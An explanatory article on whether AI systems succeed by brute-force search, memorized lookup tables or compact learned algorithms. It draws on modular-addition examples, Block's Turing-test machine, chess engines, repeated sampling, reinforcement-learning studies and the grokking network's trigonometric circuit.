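# Brute-force search and learned structure in AI: can a system reach a result without a reusable method?

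## What brute-force search, lookup tables and algorithms are

Computer scientists distinguish several ways a machine can arrive at a correct answer. In a brute-force search, the machine tests large numbers of candidate answers, with little or no information about where the right one is. A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input, so the machine retrieves the answer without computing it. An algorithm is a finite procedure that works on every input of a given kind and is much shorter than the list of answers it produces. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a useful answer on some inputs and a wrong answer or no answer on others.

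Brute-force search, lookup tables and algorithms can look exactly alike from the outside. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now translate, write software and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about which of these the systems mostly rely on. The answer affects what to expect when a system is given an unfamiliar problem, because an algorithm is a reusable method that carries over from a solved case to others, while a stored answer works for only one case.

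### One sum, worked three ways

Addition modulo 113 is a small enough task that the differences can be counted. It works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 70 plus 60 is 130, which is past 112, so we subtract 113 and get 17.

A brute-force program starts at 0 and checks whether each candidate differs from 130 by a multiple of 113. It rejects 0 through 16 and accepts 17. Over all possible sums, it needs 57 tries on average and at most 113.

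A lookup table needs an entry for each pair of numbers, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Each entry is one of 113 values, which takes about 6.8 bits to record, so the full table is about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. In exchange, each answer takes only one lookup. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the everyday example of children who use more memory to do less computation by memorizing their multiplication tables.

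The third way is a rule: add the numbers, and if the result is 113 or more, subtract 113. In the programming language Python this is `(a+b)%113`, nine characters or 72 bits, less than a thousandth of the table. (That count leaves out Python itself, but Python is a fixed cost, the same for a modulus of any size.)

Now suppose the clock has 127 hours instead.

| Method | Length | Work for each answer | What a modulus of 127 requires |
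|---|---|---|---|
| Search | One line | 57 tries on average, 113 at most | Change one number; up to 127 tries |
| Table | 12,769 entries, about 87,000 bits | One fetch | 16,129 entries, of which the old table has 6,441 right |
| Rule | One line, 72 bits | One addition, at most one subtraction | Change one number |

In the old table, 6,441 entries are right by luck, because those sums are too small to run past the end of either dial. Adding the numbers and ignoring the clock is therefore a heuristic that gives the correct answer for the same 6,441 pairs, slightly over half of the original 12,769.

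The search program is about as short as the rule, but it takes far longer to run when the modulus is large. With a modulus 100 digits long, the rule still needs one addition and at most one subtraction, while the search could need around 10^100 tries, which no computer will ever finish. The table becomes unwieldy at much smaller moduli. For a modulus of 1,000,003, it would fill about 2.5 terabytes, while the rule would grow by only four characters.

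*Learning Algorithms from Data* (Zaremba, 2016) defines an algorithm as any function that a short program can express. Such a function has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The addition that children learn at school is an algorithm by this definition, but a database of users and their passwords is not, because no program much shorter than the database could reproduce it. Most real tasks combine short rules with memorized data. School addition relies on a small memorized table of single-digit sums. Translating Polish into English takes a large store of word pairs, though Zaremba points out that a good translator would also use small algorithms, such as the one that turns "teach" into "teaching".

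### Neural networks and their training

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units called neurons, loosely inspired by brain cells. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes.

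That makes training a kind of search. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017) that the programmer states a goal and a rough skeleton of a program, and the computer searches the programs that fit the skeleton for one that works. A very crude search needs no mathematics. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a primer on the blog Cold Takes, describes starting with a random strategy for tic-tac-toe, changing a few of its moves at random, keeping the change if the new strategy beats the old one, and repeating.

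Neural networks learn by a much better-informed version of this. After each batch of examples, the computer works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then changes all the weights slightly at once, each in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with the next batch.

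Training a network with gradients is far from trying every possible set of weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 113. Their main network had a little over 200,000 weights, calculated from the dimensions they give. If each weight could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have about 60,000 digits, yet the training run took 40,000 steps. Gradients make this possible, but they don't guarantee finding the best network, because they describe only the slope around the current weights.

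Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call correct performance on inputs outside the training data generalization. A table of the training pairs contains no answers for the other 8,900 or so, so by that stage the network must have been using another method, which was based on trigonometry. The network's size would not have revealed this, because even at one bit per weight it could have stored the complete table twice.

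Many systems also search after training, while people are using them, by trying large numbers of moves, answers or proofs. This run-time search is separate from the search that set the weights.

### Training, computation and output

A method may therefore be present or missing in three places, and it is easy to confuse them in an argument.

One is the training that produced the network, which in the clock experiment was gradient descent, the repeated nudging of weights just described. This method is reusable, since the same procedure also trains networks to translate or recognize faces, but it contains nothing about clocks or remainders. The network could have come out of a blind numerical search and still add by a proper rule.

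Networks with the same layout and training data can compute their answers differently. The clock network answered the training pairs correctly both early in training and 10,000 passes later, but only the later version had a way to work out the other pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the same point about language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers train these models to predict the next word or piece of a word, but we can tell little from that objective about how a model makes its predictions. A single model may recite some passages from memory, handle other cases with shallow heuristics, and handle others with a compact circuit, a part of the network whose units and connections together carry out an identifiable computation.

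The remaining place is the output that people receive. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, noted that it came with a four-page announcement but no paper. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, began a version for human readers. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that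 it did not prove outright. The proof was certified before anyone had finished a readable account of its method, so it remains open whether Claude got there through a compact idea or a vast number of attempts.

A rule can also produce a lookup table. For example, a program could use the one-line rule for the clock to print all 12,769 sums, and the printout would be a lookup table.

### Block's conversation machine

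The search, the table and the rule give the same answers to all of those 12,769 sums, so a list of correct answers can't show which method produced it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, makes the best-known argument of this kind, applied to conversation. It argues against the idea that anything able to pass the Turing test must be intelligent. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which.

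Block imagined a very large team of programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. The judge responds, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can do this for the full hour, whatever the judge types.

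Such a machine would pass, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer had worked out every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the man can play. Block concluded that how a system produces its behavior matters, and that at least one way of producing it, fetching stored replies, does not count as intelligence. He still allowed that beings with mental machinery quite different from that of humans, such as Martians, could be intelligent.

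Block himself raised the objection that the list would be too large to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That seems a fair defense of his argument about the definition, but the size of the list means that no actual machine could work this way.

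Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a real machine of this type could keep up a conversation. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations that the table has to cover, so the length it can handle grows only with the logarithm of its storage. Shieber assumed that the table could use the entire universe, with one bit in every volume of the smallest size that physics allows, and rounded the total up to 10^200 bits. That is enough to cover about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the limit is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even with 10^1000 times as much storage, the limit would be only about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, put the limit at 37 seconds for a machine the size of the universe, or 27 seconds after accounting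 for the time signals take to cross it. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

So a program that fits on ordinary hardware and talks sensibly for an hour, on any subject the judge chooses, is not Block's machine. The judge must be free to choose the subject because a table of replies to likely questions could get through a predictable interview. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the size of a table like Block's grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and that a compact program that does the same job needs a different explanation. He describes a common proposal that such a program must contain abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, but takes no position on what that would imply about minds.

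The physical argument does not apply to small tasks, since the table for the clock fits on any phone. For conversation, it rules out only the complete table, and many other designs are possible between that and a single elegant procedure. Block himself suggested combining a modest number of stored exchanges with a set of tricks, like those of a 1966 program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and returning stock replies.

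Researchers place today's networks at different points in that space, and four views cover most of the disagreement. The first is that modern AI succeeds mainly by very large-scale search, both in training and at run time. The second is that training finds compact algorithms, which is why networks can handle inputs they have never seen. The third is that networks learn many narrow rules, which together cover enough cases to look like general skill. The fourth is that some correct solutions may have no short description, so there may not always be a short method to find.

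## The view that today's AI succeeds by search on a large scale

### The comparison with Deep Blue

Soon after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, the neuroscientist Tony Zador (2026), in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compared Claude's approach with the way IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves far deeper than any person could. Zador argued that proving a theorem is similar, because the axioms already imply every theorem and the difficulty is finding a route from the axioms to the theorem through an enormous number of branching arguments. He added that in mathematics the search has to be wide as well as deep, and that only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all the fields at once. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported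 that a mathematician had already made the same comparison about an earlier AI proof, on the equations of fluid flow.

Terence Tao's forecasts give the view some support. Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao, a mathematician, expected a problem like the Riemann hypothesis to require either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October Tao still thought the hypothesis was beyond AI, and he guessed that humans and AIs together might make further progress around 2050. The proof arrived five weeks later and, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, needed no new kind of mathematics. If all the ingredients were already in the literature, finding the right combination looks like a search problem, although the proof may still have required Tao's other possibility, a new connection between old areas.

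Zador also tried to measure the breadth of the search. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each file in five Lean proofs to a field by the file's name and the names of the results in it. Two of the proofs came from AI (Riemann and the fluid-flow proof) and three from humans (Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture).

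For each proof, Zador calculated the effective number of fields, which is 12 if the steps are spread evenly over twelve fields and much lower if nearly all of them are in one. He also counted how often a step in one field uses a step from another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 effective fields and 29% of its links between different fields. Mathematicians had told Zador that AI proofs range more widely than human ones, and he concluded that the map largely supports this.

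He acknowledges that he is not a mathematician, that a program did all the sorting from names and text, and that he placed the steps of the Fermat and fluid-flow proofs more roughly than the rest. Five proofs is also a tiny sample, and a proof of 17 million lines may touch many fields just because it is long. More basically, the map describes the finished proof, not how Claude found it. A proof could touch twelve fields because Claude tried millions of combinations, or because it knew twelve fields well and needed few tries.

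The search can't have been blind. A proof that takes 1,000 steps, with only two options at each, has about 10^301 possible paths. A machine testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't distinguish a valid step that leads to the theorem from a valid step that leads nowhere, so something else has to guide the search. In an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, a research version of Claude raised the share of the zeros (the points the hypothesis is about) proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says the model drew on decades of work by mathematicians to do so.

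The version of this view worth defending is that modern AI succeeds through a great deal of guided search. Researchers can measure how much the search and the guide each contribute in chess, but not yet in mathematics.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), made the best-known general argument for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival approach that relies on general methods and much more computing overtakes it, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

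Chess is his first example. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive, deep search beat Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

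This is good evidence that more computing tends to beat hand-built knowledge. It is weaker evidence that AI succeeds by search, since Sutton names both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computing. His advice is about what researchers should put into a system. As for what a system contains after training, he wants AI agents "that can discover like we can", though he doesn't expect their discoveries to be neat. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks it is a mistake to look for simple accounts of them.

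### Chess from Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Even at Deep Blue's speed, a machine can't see very far into a chess game by examining every possible move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, against perhaps two a second for Kasparov. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 30^7, or 22 billion, ways to play the next seven half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). Deep Blue could get through those in under two minutes, but looking eight half-moves ahead would take it 55 minutes, and looking nine ahead would take more than a day.

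Engines like Deep Blue therefore skip lines that can't affect the decision. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. At best this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of positions to about its square root, which doubles the depth the program can search. The program also has to estimate which side is better at the end of each line, and Deep Blue's engineers wrote the rules for this by hand. They set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, then added more to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers. Deep Blue is a somewhat imperfect example of brute force because it combined a huge search with a great deal of human chess knowledge.

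AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, kept the search but dropped the hand-written knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave it only the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations, favoring moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried. After each game AlphaZero plays against itself, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimates better match the result, which improves later searches.

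After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. According to *AlphaZero* (2018), an article for general readers by Silver and colleagues, a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a traditional engine tens of millions.

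A good evaluation can replace a great deal of search, but not all of it. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. But according to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

A defender of the search view can fairly answer that the search had only moved from play to training. To train the chess network, DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate games, and each of the 700,000 training steps used 4,096 positions, for a total of 2.9 billion positions. Nearly all of that work was search. But the resulting network could evaluate positions it had not been trained on, which a store of past results couldn't do, and it needed a thousandth of the search that its opponent did.

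Stockfish's developers later adopted a neural network for evaluation. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares versions of the engine on a position from one of the AlphaZero games, in which AlphaZero was a pawn down. Stockfish 8 and 11, with hand-written evaluation, searched about 7.5 million positions a second on the test machine and gave Black a slight advantage. Stockfish 12, with the network, searched 4.6 million a second and scored the position as level. The better evaluation has outweighed the loss of speed. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on a standard computer list, ahead of 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Both engines combine search with a learned evaluation.

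### Chess without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how strong the learned part of a chess program is without search. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, an engine that relies on search, to score every legal move in every position. At a twentieth of a second per move, the 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the scores. Their program plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without examining any replies.

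The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs take greater advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes. They also ran a tournament between engines with and without search, and tested each engine on 10,000 puzzles.

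| Engine | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network alone | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network alone | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

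The engines differ in training and in the information they receive, so the safest comparisons are between two versions of the same engine. Adding a search of 400 simulations raised Leela's rating by 440 points. Under the usual rating formula, the version with search should score about 93% against the version without it. This is a large gain from a search that is tiny by Deep Blue's standards.

Memorization doesn't explain the transformer's results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, and almost every real game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Still, the network imitates Stockfish imperfectly. It isn't given the history of the game, so it can accidentally allow a draw by repetition. When several moves all look completely winning, it may switch between plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this last problem by letting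 Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the program still used some search.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays well without an outside search might rely on pattern recognition or work through future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead in the network that suggests moves to Leela, with the outside search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because shallow pattern matching was less likely to solve those.

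In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two half-moves later. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the internal numbers for a single square from that run into the original run, and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this across all the puzzles. In one middle layer, swapping the numbers for the square of the later move cut the odds of the right move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in either of White's two moves or in the alteration, the largest drop was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

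They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, cut the odds by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple reader, called a probe, to predict the later move from the network's internal numbers. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, so it wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

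This is strong evidence that training can produce look-ahead inside a network without explicit programming. However, the puzzles were unusually tactical, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play for each. They did not show that the network compares several lines, as search normally does.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later found signs that Leela's network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, though this varied a lot between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identified which internal features raise or lower the probability of each candidate move in a newer Leela network, and found that different candidates had largely separate pathways running in parallel. This resembles weighing alternatives, but it falls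 short of a tree search, in which the result of one line determines where to look next.

Lin and colleagues also describe a position where White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, but gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this to the network putting too much weight on defense.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that mistakes of this kind are common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They checked which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. It showed all the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the network toward safer play. When the researchers adjusted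 the network's internal numbers to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

An outside search also corrected these errors, with Leela's own training search finding the right move 99.4% of the time on the same puzzles. Although a general preference for safe moves is sensible in most games, it is wrong in these, and checking the actual consequences exposes the error. This is probably the best argument for keeping a search even when the learned judgment is excellent.

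### Many attempts at one problem

Language models can search at run time too, most simply by trying again. A model normally picks each next word partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem comes out differently. Researchers measure the benefit with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

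pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average (a pass@1 of 1%), its chance of solving it at least once is 9.6% in 10 attempts (pass@10) and 63% in 100 (pass@100). With 1,000 attempts, success is practically certain.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, so more attempts alone took it past the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time. Across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold.

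The chance of success per attempt must vary greatly between problems, because 250 attempts with a 15.9% chance each would have solved virtually all of them, yet 44% remained unsolved. For most of the unsolved problems, the chance was probably around 1% or lower, and for some it may have been effectively zero.

The attempts are also far from random. There are 10^250 possible sequences of 50 words or symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Many fixes might work, but random typing would still never find one. The model finds one within 250 attempts for more than half of the problems because training has ruled out nearly everything else. As in chess, a modest search adds a lot when the network already favors promising options.

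Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognize success. Software tests can check a fix automatically and Lean can check a proof, but no such check can pick out the best of 250 business plans. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If the search view is right, AI should improve fastest on tasks whose results can be tested.

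### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Automatic checking is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers let a base model, which has learned to predict text, attempt problems whose solutions a program can check. They then adjust the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

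*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied pass@k to this question across several model families and kinds of problem. The trained models did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts, but the base models did better when given many. This can happen if, for example, a base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of five problems and a 2% chance on each of another five. Suppose training raises the first chance to 80% but lowers the second to zero, so that the trained model can't solve the last five problems however many attempts it gets.

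| Attempts at each problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve five problems at all. The 2025 paper also reports that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and concludes that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

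On that reading, reinforcement learning does the search in advance. The base model would need many attempts to find a good answer, so developers run those attempts during training and adjust the weights so that the model produces such answers straight away. Ruoss and colleagues did something similar when they trained a network on 24 years' worth of Stockfish's evaluations. This fits the search view well if we set aside the base model's own abilities, which came from learning to predict text. The dispute doesn't address how those abilities work.

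High scores at large k may overstate what a base model can do, particularly in mathematics, where checkers often test only the final number. A model can reach the correct number through bad reasoning or by chance. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. The claim that a base model can "already" solve a problem also needs a limit on k, because a model that gives every possible text some tiny probability could produce every proof ever written, given enough attempts.

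Two papers from 2026 offer an explanation for the pattern, and both suggest that it can be changed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often fails to extend what a model can solve. When every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that require something new. The paper argues that some outside structure has to come first, and proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. It counts training as having added something if the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, which is a reasonable test for the whole dispute. By that test, the paper argues, a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

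*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines the opposite problem, in which training destroys abilities. The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training typically draws a small group of attempts at each problem. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries and the group has 16 attempts, about 85% of groups contain no success. Training on other problems can meanwhile make the model lose the rare solution. The paper proposes reinforcing only the problems that the base model solves often enough, and keeping the model close to its original behavior on the rest. In a study of 3,000 problems, this preserved the rare solutions that ordinary training lost. These losses seem to come from how developers usually run the training, and they aren't inevitable.

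In AlphaZero, by comparison, reinforcement learning clearly did add an ability. AlphaZero began with random play. If one legal move in 30 is strong, a random player's chance of finding forty strong moves in a row is about one in 10^59, so no feasible number of attempts would have produced a superhuman game from the untrained network. Nine hours of training produced one because AlphaZero always played against itself. Its opponent was as weak as it was, so some games ended in a win even at the start, and each improvement made the next one reachable with a fairly small search. A language model facing a problem it never solves has no such opponent to provide intermediate steps, and a curriculum is an attempt to supply them.

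## The view that training finds compact algorithms

AlphaZero's network can judge chess positions that never came up in its training. Supporters of the second view think this ability to handle new inputs is the main thing to explain about modern AI. They agree that training is a search, but hold that it succeeds because it ends at something like a short program, which works on new inputs because it captures the rule behind its training examples. They call this the program synthesis hypothesis. It is common among researchers at the leading AI companies and among those who study how networks work internally, although they rarely set out the whole case in one place.

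### Solomonoff's ideal

The idea of learning as a search for short programs goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. In the 1960s he worked out how an ideal learner should choose among the infinitely many explanations that fit any set of observations. His answer turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, into arithmetic. The learner considers every possible program and discards those that contradict the observations. Each remaining program gets a weight:

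weight = 2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The learner predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

The clock sums show how strong this preference is. If the learner has seen Nanda and colleagues' 3,800 or so training sums, the one-line rule takes 72 bits, and a table of just those answers takes about 26,000 bits. Both fit the observations perfectly, but the rule gets roughly 2^26,000 times the weight of the table, so it determines the learner's prediction for every unseen sum. Under some assumptions, a learner of this kind provably learns any pattern a computer could generate, given enough data.

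Nobody can run this method, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. The learner can therefore never be sure whether a short program that is still running will eventually match the data. A time limit makes the method computable but far too slow to be practical, because the number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit. One line of Python can be 72 bits long. There are nearly 5 × 10^21 strings of that length, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 150,000 years.

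According to the hypothesis, gradient descent reaches similar solutions, simple mechanisms that fit the data, without listing programs and testing them. This is surprising because the error that training reduces normally doesn't include program length, so any preference for short programs must come from somewhere else.

### What counts as a program

Any neural network is a program in that a computer runs it, but supporters of the hypothesis use the word more narrowly, for a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The standard models of computation all have this property. A Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. Supporters compare an untrained network to a chip with a grid of generic components that can be configured into many different circuits, and they compare training to configuring the chip.

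The limit on inputs matters because without it, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole task. Suppose the task is to determine whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. A table needs a row for each setting of the switches, or 1,048,576 rows. A chain of 19 small pieces can do the same task. The first piece compares two switches, and each later piece combines the result so far with one more switch. Each piece needs only four rows, so the chain needs 76. All 19 pieces are identical, so a program could store one and reuse it.

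This definition doesn't limit a program's total length. A program made of small pieces can still be enormous, so finding such pieces inside a network doesn't show that its solution is compact. The claim that training favors simplicity needs separate evidence.

### How a network learned to add

The best evidence for both claims comes from the addition network. According to Nanda and colleagues, Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often began solving new cases long after they had mastered the training cases. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, to see what had changed inside it.

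The network starts by giving each number a position on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113. The main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 sits at about 70 degrees and 90 sits at about 54 degrees. These angles add up to about 124 degrees, the position of 27, which is the correct answer to 50 + 90 on the clock. Circles suit this task because a full turn returns to the same place, just as adding 113 does on the clock.

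The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the angles of the two inputs:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c, from 0 to 112. Apart from some differences in how heavily each frequency counts, the score of each answer is

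score(c) = sum over the five frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The correct answer reaches that maximum on every circle, so for 50 + 90 the answer 27 scores 5, while 28 scores about −1.97.

One circle alone barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With only frequency 14, the correct answer, 27, scores 1, but 19 and 35 score 0.998, because changing the answer by 8 moves it almost a full turn around that circle. With all five circles, 27 scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 11 and 43, score only 2.59, because the five waves all peak at the correct answer and partly cancel out everywhere else.

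The training data contained only sums and their answers, with nothing about circles or trigonometry. The network still needs some memory to store a position for each of the 113 numbers, but the procedure that uses these positions covers all 12,769 pairs.

### Testing the explanation by removing parts

A pattern in the weights can be misleading, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablation tests, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect, in this case on the network's loss. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct answer a probability close to 100%, and would be about 4.7 if it gave all 113 answers an equal chance.

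| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the sine and cosine signals for those frequencies in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those signals and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing everything the explanation left out slightly improved the network's performance, and removing what the explanation relied on made it worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies also made it clearly worse. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. It is hard to see how a network that looked up its answers could pass these tests.

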